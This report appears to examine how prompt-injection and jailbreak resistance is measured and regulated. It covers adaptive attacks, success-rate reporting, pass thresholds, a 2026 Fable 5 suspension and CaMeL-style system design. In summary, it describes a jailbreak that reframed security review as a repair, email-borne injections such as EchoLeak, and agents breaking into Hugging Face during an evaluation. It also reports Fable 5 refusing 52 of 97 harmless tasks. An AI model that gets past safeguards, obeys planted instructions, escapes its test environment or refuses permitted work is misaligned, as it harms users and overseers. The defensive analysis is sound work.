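| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested on that model with the fixed attack would have received a perfect score whether or not it worked. The adaptive search does show differences between the defences. Spotlighting seems to help GPT-5 Mini considerably and Gemini hardly at all. PIGuard helps both models, but Gemini completed only 39 per cent of the benchmark's tasks with it, compared with 74 per cent without it.

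In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one person succeeded in each. Yet the competition's success rates per submission were often tiny, for example 0.2 per cent in one challenge with GPT-5 Mini. Some rates were also higher with a filter than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter on, compared with 9.3 per cent with it off. The filter probably didn't make the model weaker, because the competition rewarded short attacks. People who had already succeeded therefore had reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each success raised the rate.

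The study doesn't show that every defence fails. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, the filter's confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. They left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They also warn against using these results to rank the 12 defences, since the tests differed.

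Later work has mostly supported the main finding. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, failed up to 50.0 per cent of the time against adaptive ones.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks an agent's actions against rules outside the model. They found that it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and that an adaptive attack then succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. They call this one small-scale data point because they used a weak model and a single handwritten attack template. The adaptive attack was probably not strong, since it did worse than the fixed ones, so the result is encouraging for this kind of defence but far from conclusive.

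By autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, asked whether this meant developers had solved prompt injection. They built an attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and copy each other's best attempts, and concluded that its strongest versions still succeeded against even the most robust models they tested. Every model's resistance dropped as the attacking model became more capable. A success rate measured today may therefore be too low next year, even if the tested model stays the same.

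Kurakin and colleagues also report that most researchers keep their adaptive attack programs private for fear of misuse, and that the one public program others can reproduce has a very low success rate even on older models. If a rule merely required "an adaptive attack", a developer could run that program and report an excellent result.

### Cost and time to the first success

Testers can instead report how much money or time an attacker needs to succeed. If each try has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the first success takes 200 tries on average, and multiplying that by the price of a try gives the expected cost. FAR.AI reports its results in dollars, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports hours of expert work. These figures are useful even when every model eventually breaks, because they can still distinguish a model that takes minutes to break from one that takes days.

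Scenarios that never break complicate this measure because they have no first success to count. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries to break GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, but that median covers only scenarios in which the search succeeded. The search failed in 53 per cent of all scenarios, so the median over all of them is more than 800 queries. A developer or a critic could mislead readers by quoting either median without the share of scenarios that did not break.

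The resources needed for one attempt also depend on the method. A person may need several minutes to write an attack that a program produces in seconds. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a single short string. Some studies would count all of those queries as one attempt. Estimates of expert time depend on how skilled the experts are, what access they have and whether they already know a similar attack.

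Nasr and colleagues argue that making an attack expensive does not make a system secure, and that a defence doesn't work if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on ordinary hardware. That is the right standard for a defence that is claimed to stop any attacker, but a regulator worried about ordinary fraudsters still has good reason to care whether an attack costs $50 or $50,000.

### Tests that a model has seen or can recognise

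Developers train models on internet text, which includes research papers and code containing published attacks. Some also deliberately train on known attacks, as several developers of the 12 defences did. The attack success rate on a public test may therefore be low because the model was trained on the attacks in that test. Testers can check for this by using new attacks of similar difficulty.

Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, works only if they stay private during testing. A developer receives every test item sent to a model on its servers, so the tester needs an agreement that the developer won't store the items or train on them.

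A model may also recognise that it is in a test without having seen the items before. AgentDojo's published examples mention a fictional company called Blue Sparrow Tech. A model whose training data included that name could associate it with prompt injection and act more cautiously than it would in a real office. Recognition could also raise the attack success rate, because a model that treats the setting as fictional may be more likely to follow the injected instructions. Testers can change the names, fill the mailbox with realistic messages and run the same attacks again. A large change in the rate would show that the original setting was affecting the result, but a similar rate wouldn't rule out that the model recognised both versions as tests.

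Kurakin and colleagues use harmless actions as the attacker's goals. A model might refuse a planted instruction to steal files because theft looks wrong, yet obey one to record someone's blood pressure. Only a test with harmless goals shows whether the model ignores instructions from untrusted text in general. The researchers add that an attacker can combine harmless steps to cause harm. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals together make a ransomware attack.

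### What a report has to state

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check a result, and much of their list would suit a regulator. A published rate needs at least the following information:

- what counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong in each direction on this model's answers;
- whether the rate counts attempts, scenarios or attackers, and how it changes with the number of tries, for example at 1, 10 and 100;
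- how many different scenarios and attacks the testers used, with a confidence interval;
- when the attackers wrote the attacks, and whether they could revise them against this model and its defences;
- the attackers' experience, time, computing power and access, including any feedback that a real attacker wouldn't get;
- the exact version and settings of the model, and which safeguards were on;
- the result of making the same requests plainly, with the same number of tries;
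- how many legitimate requests or tasks the model handled correctly under the same safeguards;
- whether the developer could have seen the test items beforehand.

Many attacks also have adjustable settings, such as the number of examples or rounds of conversation. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that testers report how far the best setting's success rate is from the average. It also recommends reporting the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded, since a single setting can fail on requests where others would succeed.

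Testers should also keep the outcome of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier ones weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates on a common basis.

For the bank, a usable result might read: "Attackers who could email the assistant and revise their message up to 100 times obtained a customer's statement in 12 of 300 scenarios (4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.3 to 6.9 per cent). They wrote the attacks in November for this version of the model, with the bank's filters switched on."

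## Where to set the pass threshold

Setting a pass threshold means deciding how much failure to accept, and that amount can't be zero. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. But the proof doesn't show how long an attacker would take to find a prompt that works, so a regulator can still require that successful attacks be rare, difficult or of little use.

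Regulators have five main options. A regulator can set a fixed rate, list the attacks that a model must withstand, require developers to match the best current practice, or limit the severity of any jailbreak that testers find. Or it can set no threshold and instead make developers test, explain and fix.

### A fixed rate

China's rules for chatbots are the clearest example. In February 2024 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published TC260-003, a technical document on the security of generative AI services. It was the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is only recommended, as the "T" indicates, but companies must register generative AI services they offer to the Chinese public, and the authorities expect a security assessment that broadly follows the standard.

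Under TC260-003, a provider builds three banks of questions:

- at least 2,000 questions that might draw out prohibited content, covering 31 risks that range from inciting subversion to discrimination and leaking trade secrets;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse;
- at least 500 questions that sound sensitive but that the model should answer, for example about China's political system, its history, or a person's health.

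Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions from the largest bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. They also ask at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They ask at least 300 more from a bank of questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The national standard uses the same three percentages. With the smallest samples, a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers, 15 answers to questions it should have refused and 15 refusals of questions it should have answered.

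With a fixed pass rate, a provider knows in advance what it has to achieve, and anyone with the questions can check the result. The ceiling on false refusals also stops a provider from passing by refusing everything. If the question bank resembles what people ask, a 90 per cent pass rate on ordinary content questions suggests that roughly one in ten answers to such questions will be unacceptable.

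Attackers choose their questions deliberately, though. Someone who wants one forbidden answer will look for the 15 questions that got through and reword the other 285. Good results on plain questions are also a poor guide to results under attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them did worse under jailbreak attack than in their ordinary safety ratings.

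A single percentage also gives every failure the same weight, whether the unacceptable answer is an insult or instructions for making a nerve agent. And because each provider writes its own questions, a provider that writes harder questions makes its own test harder to pass.

A regulator could still set a maximum success rate for attacks if it also fixed who attacks and how many attempts they get. For the bank's email assistant, it might require that skilled testers with 100 attempts per scenario can obtain a customer's statement in no more than 5 per cent of scenarios. However, that limit would become harder to meet every year as testers acquired better attack software.

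### A listed set of known attacks

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards covers only attacks that developers can already know about. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes the standard as a minimum, not an upper limit.

A list like this is good for catching neglect, because developers know the attacks in advance and can't claim surprise, and a court can see whether the model withstood them. A regulator can also set a strict pass threshold, since a failure rate that would be acceptable against new attacks is too high against ones that have been public for a year.

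A list of required attacks fails mainly because developers train on it while attackers also use methods outside it. In *Jailbreak 0.7* (2026), MLCommons plans to review its classification of attacks periodically as new strategies emerge, while keeping it stable enough to compare results over time. These aims conflict because, once the list changes, a lower score could mean either that the model has become weaker or that the attacks have become harder. MLCommons also wants to build each attack as code that others can audit and rerun, which would at least let testers run the new attacks on an old model.

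### Parity with the best current practice

Under a parity rule, a developer passes if its model resists attack about as well as the best comparable models. Regulators don't have to choose an arbitrary number, and the standard rises as defences improve.

The hijacking results that iAfrica reported and the jailbreak results that FAR.AI reported vary enough between developers for such a rule to matter. FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one company's model can try another's, so the weakest widely available model limits how much the strongest model's safeguards protect the public.

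Under a parity rule, a model already on sale can fail without changing, because a more secure model has been released. Suppose the rule allowed up to twice the best model's hijacking rate. In Gray Swan's results of July 2026, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against its successor, Opus 5. Opus 4.8 would have passed until Opus 5 appeared and lowered the limit to 4.0 per cent. A regulator could avoid this by comparing models only at release, or by giving existing customers time to switch.

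A more serious problem is that even the most secure models may not be secure enough. The UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If skilled attackers can break all the leading models in an afternoon, those models would all still pass. Developers would also have a reason not to raise the standard, since their own next model would have to meet it.

"Best" also needs a definition. A model may resist jailbreaks well because it turns away many legitimate users, and a rule that ignored this would push competitors to do the same. Open-weight developers can't copy a classifier that runs on a company's servers, so comparing them only with one another would be fairer to them. But it would also accept more danger from their models, even though a model's openness makes no difference to a victim. Parity therefore works better for hijacking than for help with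 weapons, because much of the defence against hijacking is in the model and the harm is usually limited.

### A limit on severity

With a severity limit, regulators expect testers to find jailbreaks, and a developer might pass if none of them exceeds a certain severity. This comes closest to measuring how much harm an attacker could do, which is what the public cares about.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for this, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from level 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to level 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

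- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, and that they have kept confidential, can score zero.

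The assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, they can raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The model's output is the same in both cases, but the severity is lower today because attackers no longer need the model.

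This is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but it creates a problem for a threshold that has to last. The tools attackers already have include other AI models. As those models improve, a given jailbreak scores lower, even if attacks in general are becoming more common and more damaging. A company with weak safeguards can also lower the scores of jailbreaks of other companies' models, by making the same help easy to get from its own. A regulator could have assessors score each jailbreak twice, against today's tools and against those of a fixed year, to show how much of an apparent improvement comes from the change in available tools.

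The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It also covers cyber jailbreaks and uses almost the same four criteria, which Business Standard lists as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) explains that assessors score each criterion from 0 to 3, and that the ratings reflect both how severe a jailbreak is and how likely attackers are to use it. The baseline also changes as the available tools change. The Forum called this an initial release and invited comments until 21 December 2026.

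Developers wrote both frameworks. Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Developers know their own models best, but a company that scores a jailbreak of its own model is also deciding how serious the consequences will be for itself. Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level offers some protection, but a company could still score the axes leniently.

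Resilient Cyber compares the proposals with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. US agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide which flaws to fix and by when, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced that approach with one that takes more account of circumstances. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS score alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique does more damage when used on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot. The article suggests an independent body such as OWASP should maintain the framework. Its author helped found OWASP's own scoring project, but the argument for independence still holds.

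Another weakness of using a severity limit as the pass threshold is that testers can only score the jailbreaks they find. A developer could pass because its testers were unskilled or gave up early. The threshold therefore has to include a minimum search effort. For example, a model could pass if independent experts spent 300 hours testing it and found no jailbreak above level 2.

### No threshold, but a duty to test, explain and fix

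The last option is to require developers to test, publish the results, explain why they accept the remaining risk, and fix serious weaknesses by a deadline. This option suits attacks that nobody can reliably stop. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act currently works much like this.

A duty to fix jailbreaks depends on someone reporting them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers need to give outside researchers effective ways to do so. In June 2026 Anthropic opened a programme where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock, and promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class.

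"Fix" has no natural end point, because a developer can block one wording of an attack and leave a dozen others. A well-written explanation can also excuse almost anything. If the regulator loses patience, it has to decide on the spot what level of failure is unacceptable, as the US government did with Fable 5.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, which was open to the public, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

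On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*).

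Most of what is public about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, after Anthropic showed her the report. According to her account, as summarised by Fortune (2026), the researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but produced patches when they presented the job as a repair. The researchers then turned its output into scripts by hand. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable itself wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

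Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5.21 p.m.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies Lutnick's letter as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and its account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why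 the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

The two sides then argued in public about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, says that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. NewKerala (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that neither the government nor the partner that reported the jailbreak agreed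 that it wasn't serious. He added that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation.

Anthropic and the administration were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced. The administration seems to have looked at what the model could do if a jailbreak went further, since an official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. The government had some reason to worry, because if researchers find a small gap two days after release, a larger one may exist. But every model on the market may have a larger gap, so this reasoning amounts to a limit on capability, and nobody had told developers about such a limit.

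Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask which standards, criteria and evidentiary thresholds his department had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide. A written threshold would have answered most of these questions before the order went out.

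Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. In a letter of 26 June, he let named organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" in a statement (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned on 1 July.

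Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had since trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had also repeated the Amazon tests on other models. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Cybersecurity Dive notes that a coalition of security experts had also argued that weaker models had the same issue.

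Anthropic also says that CAISI tested its safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear what standard the model failed on 12 June and met on 30 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that such letters don't need the review by other departments that licence applications need (S&P Global, 2026). He said companies now know that the bureau can limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional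 policymaking".

The five kinds of threshold would have treated the model differently:

| Threshold | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed rate | Probably a pass on blocked attacks, perhaps a fail on false refusals, because its filters blocked some harmless security work on purpose |
| Listed attacks | Probably a pass, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak with 1,500 combinations that summer |
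| Parity | Probably a pass, since no competitor did better in FAR.AI's tests |
| Severity limit | A pass if Anthropic scored the jailbreak, probably a fail if the administration did |
| Test, explain and fix | Unclear, because it depends on whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request to fix the problem |

None of these would have stopped the government from acting quickly. But a severity limit would have needed a scorer who was neither the developer nor the official under pressure to act, and a response that depended on the score. For example, the developer might have 30 days to fix a low-level jailbreak and a few hours to contain a critical one, with suspension only if it missed the deadline.

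### Blocked attacks and false refusals

According to Anthropic's draft, Fable's classifiers are meant to block cybersecurity requests for prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and for high-risk work that both attackers and professionals do, such as developing exploits. They also block a large share of requests that are probably harmless, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only this margin, and the company says the Amazon technique got no further.

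A developer that widens the margin by blocking more harmless requests gives testers more refusals to bypass, so a threshold that counts every jailbreak would penalise caution. If Fable had been designed to review code for anyone who asked, Amazon's researchers would have had no refusal to bypass and nothing to report. Testers can avoid penalising caution by counting only the jailbreaks that reach content the developer's policy treats as harmful.

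A margin also burdens legitimate users. Moussouris told Axios that defenders need models to help them in exactly the way the Amazon report described. While researching jailbreaks for an article, a Resilient Cyber writer asked Fable for recent literature, and the classifier passed him to the older Opus 4.8. This kind of fallback burdens users less than a refusal, but testers should still record it because the user gets a weaker answer.

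Suppose a model receives a million requests on security subjects, of which 100 come from attackers. One setting of the classifier blocks 95 of the attackers' requests and 0.5 per cent of the rest, or about 5,000. A stricter setting blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 2 per cent of the rest, or about 20,000. The stricter setting therefore stops four more malicious requests but also blocks about 15,000 more legitimate ones. That is justified if each of the four could lead to an epidemic. If each would only produce a slightly better phishing email, the developer should choose the looser setting, particularly since some of the 15,000 legitimate requests come from people repairing the software that phishers attack.

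A threshold should consist of two numbers, a limit on successful attacks and a limit on false refusals, and both should depend on the subject. China's standard already has both, although the questions it uses to test for false refusals are mostly about politics and personal characteristics. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of more than 1,000 hostile prompts, on security subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, with a harmless one, and scores a model separately for the harm in its answers and for needless refusals. For biological weapons, a regulator could set a very low limit on successful attacks and tolerate a fair number of false refusals, because few people work with dangerous pathogens. For cybersecurity, it would have to tolerate far fewer false refusals, because so many people do the work.

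### Who should revise a threshold, and how often

Any of these thresholds will go out of date. The harm that a law aims to prevent changes slowly, so legislators can write it into the statute. Attack lists, rates and the baseline for severity scores change too fast for that and depend on test data that legislators don't have. A public testing institute such as CAISI or its British counterpart is better placed to set them, with public consultation and published reasons. Developers should supply data and comments, as they do through the Frontier Model Forum, but they shouldn't have the final say on a standard that their own models must meet. The official who can order a model off the market shouldn't set the standard case by case either.

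China took about 20 months to go from its technical document to a national standard in force. That pace is acceptable for questions about prohibited content, but the AI Security Institute's timings show that resistance to jailbreaks can change greatly in six months, so an attack list probably needs revision that often. Pass rates and severity levels could stay fixed for a year, since developers need time to design for them, with an unscheduled review if someone finds a critical jailbreak or a new model is far more capable than its predecessors.

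Each revision should cover models already in use as well as new ones, because attackers keep improving. Testers could run the old and new versions of the test side by side once, to tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a weaker model. Unless the new test reveals something severe, developers of existing models should get a few months to comply, so that customers don't lose a product overnight as Fable's did. A pass should carry a date and the version of the test, so that the bank can see whether the model in its email assistant passed the current test or one that attackers have had two years to study.

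## Why a tested model can sit in an insecure system

A bank that picks a model with an up-to-date pass in security testing still has to decide what its email assistant may read and do. Those permissions can matter more than the test result, because the system's design can let even a good model do great damage or keep a bad one from doing much.

### A good model with too much access, a bad one with none

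Suppose criminals send the bank 1,000 emails containing planted instructions. The bank's model follows such instructions only 0.1 per cent of the time, a rate that would pass almost any test. But the bank lets the assistant search every customer's account and send mail to any address without a clerk's approval. On average, one of the 1,000 emails will work, and that email can expose every customer.

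Now suppose the bank uses a model that follows planted instructions 94 per cent of the time, but uses it only to summarise emails. The software shows the model one email at a time, gives it no tools or access to accounts, and displays each summary as plain text beside the original. About 940 of the emails will produce a false summary. One of these may mislead a clerk into paying a bogus invoice, but the attacker can't obtain customer records because the model never receives them.

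The bank is safer with the summariser, even though the summariser uses by far the worse model. An attack success rate estimates how often an attacker takes control, while the permissions determine what the attacker can then do. Using the better model in the summariser would still cut false summaries from about 940 to about one.

### When the product provides the way out

An AI assistant can leak data even if it isn't allowed to send email. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from an employee's emails and files, couldn't send email on its own, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a security company, found that an outsider could steal internal information through it by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, it could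 retrieve the attacker's email and follow the instructions in it. Confidential details would then leave the company as the answer appeared on the screen.

Copilot's model had obeyed a planted instruction, as most models sometimes do. Three features of the product turned this into a leak. Copilot combined strangers' emails with the company's documents in one text, it could read whatever the employee could read, and the program that displayed its answers automatically fetched some content from the internet. Microsoft had installed a filter for injected instructions, a filter for links and a list of approved internet addresses, but the researchers bypassed all three.

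Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated the severity of the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The changes Reddy and Gujral report were to the product, such as options to keep outside emails out of some of Copilot's work. A test of the model alone would have missed the flaw, because the model doesn't display its own answers.

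A related flaw, ShadowLeak, fixed in August 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft on its own computers. A bank that relies on its own logs to detect a hijacking needs to know which of the AI system's actions run on outside servers.

In 2026, weak system design also led to breaches from some of the developers' own test environments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation had reduced safeguards, so isolation was the main protection, and it failed. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, blame the year's breaches on companies that skipped basic precautions when they tested models on systems connected to the internet. Because monitoring was poor, developers didn't notice most of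 the incidents until long afterwards. These environments weren't commercial products, but the same agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a properly isolated system.

### Testing a system as if its model had failed

An integrator can test its own software without knowing how often the model fails. In one test in *Bounded Agents* (2026), the testers insert a malicious command themselves, as though an attacker already controlled the model, and check whether the surrounding software blocks it. Because the test doesn't depend on a successful injection, the choice of model has little effect on the result. Some inserted commands fail even with no defence, for example because the data they need hasn't reached the agent yet, so testers should first run the test on an undefended system.

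The bank could have a program order its assistant to forward a statement, delete a folder and look up an account that the clerk has no reason to see. If the software carries out any of these orders, the bank has found a permission to remove. This test needs no skilled attackers, and it remains useful when new styles of prompt appear. It shows how much damage a hijacking could do, while the developer's test helps to show how likely one is.

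### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, restricts a hijacked model's actions without taking away all its tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with an email assistant much like the bank's.

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to find a supplier's address in her last email and send her the signed contract. A "privileged" model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the contract. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The privileged model never sees the email or the address. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before using each tool, the interpreter checks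 those labels against a policy. The bank's policy might allow contracts to go to known suppliers but require a clerk's approval for any other address.

If the email also tells the assistant to forward a customer's statement, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false address. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, and credits the CaMeL paper with spotting this gap and closing it with labels and policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds checks before a program runs, likewise describes the remaining danger as an injection that can change a variable's value but can't give the planner instructions.

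The CaMeL paper says that the system doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and update the policies, and clerks who see too many approval requests may start accepting all of them. CaMeL also works badly when a clerk asks it to follow the instructions in an email, because the privileged model has to write its program without reading the email.

### What the separation costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the models CaMeL also caused the largest fall in the share of ordinary tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent), compared with 59 for the rival. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, which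 may have put it at a disadvantage. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67 per cent on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. It also warns that the additional model calls take time, and estimates that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

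Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for every page and pop-up it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that such plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The version it tested kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. That version was also still vulnerable to what the paper calls branch steering, in which a fake button or cookie notice sends the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for an innocent purpose.

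Such losses are easier to accept for some jobs than others. The bank might use CaMeL when its assistant handles account data or sends mail, and a less restrictive design when it only summarises. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes other designs that also gain security by preventing an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks.

### Secure parts, insecure whole

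CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this protection can disappear when agents work together. They connected three agents, each secured with CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a coordinator passed work between them. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants.

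Every agent worked as designed, but the system still sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data and kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the text in its request to the messaging agent. Agents treat requests from their coordinator as trustworthy, so the messaging agent added a step to its plan and emailed the details.

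The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no such defence and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately. None succeeded with multi-CaMeL, but it reduced completion of the 112 delegated tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

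The researchers used fixed attacks. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this doesn't prove GPT-5.5 is robust in general. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same environment, possibly because it associated the setting with attacks. The experiment with three agents is stronger evidence, because one working attack is enough to show that a system can be insecure even when each of its parts is secure. If the bank connects its assistant to a supplier's, it needs to test the two together, even if each has passed separately.

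### Which version of the model was under test

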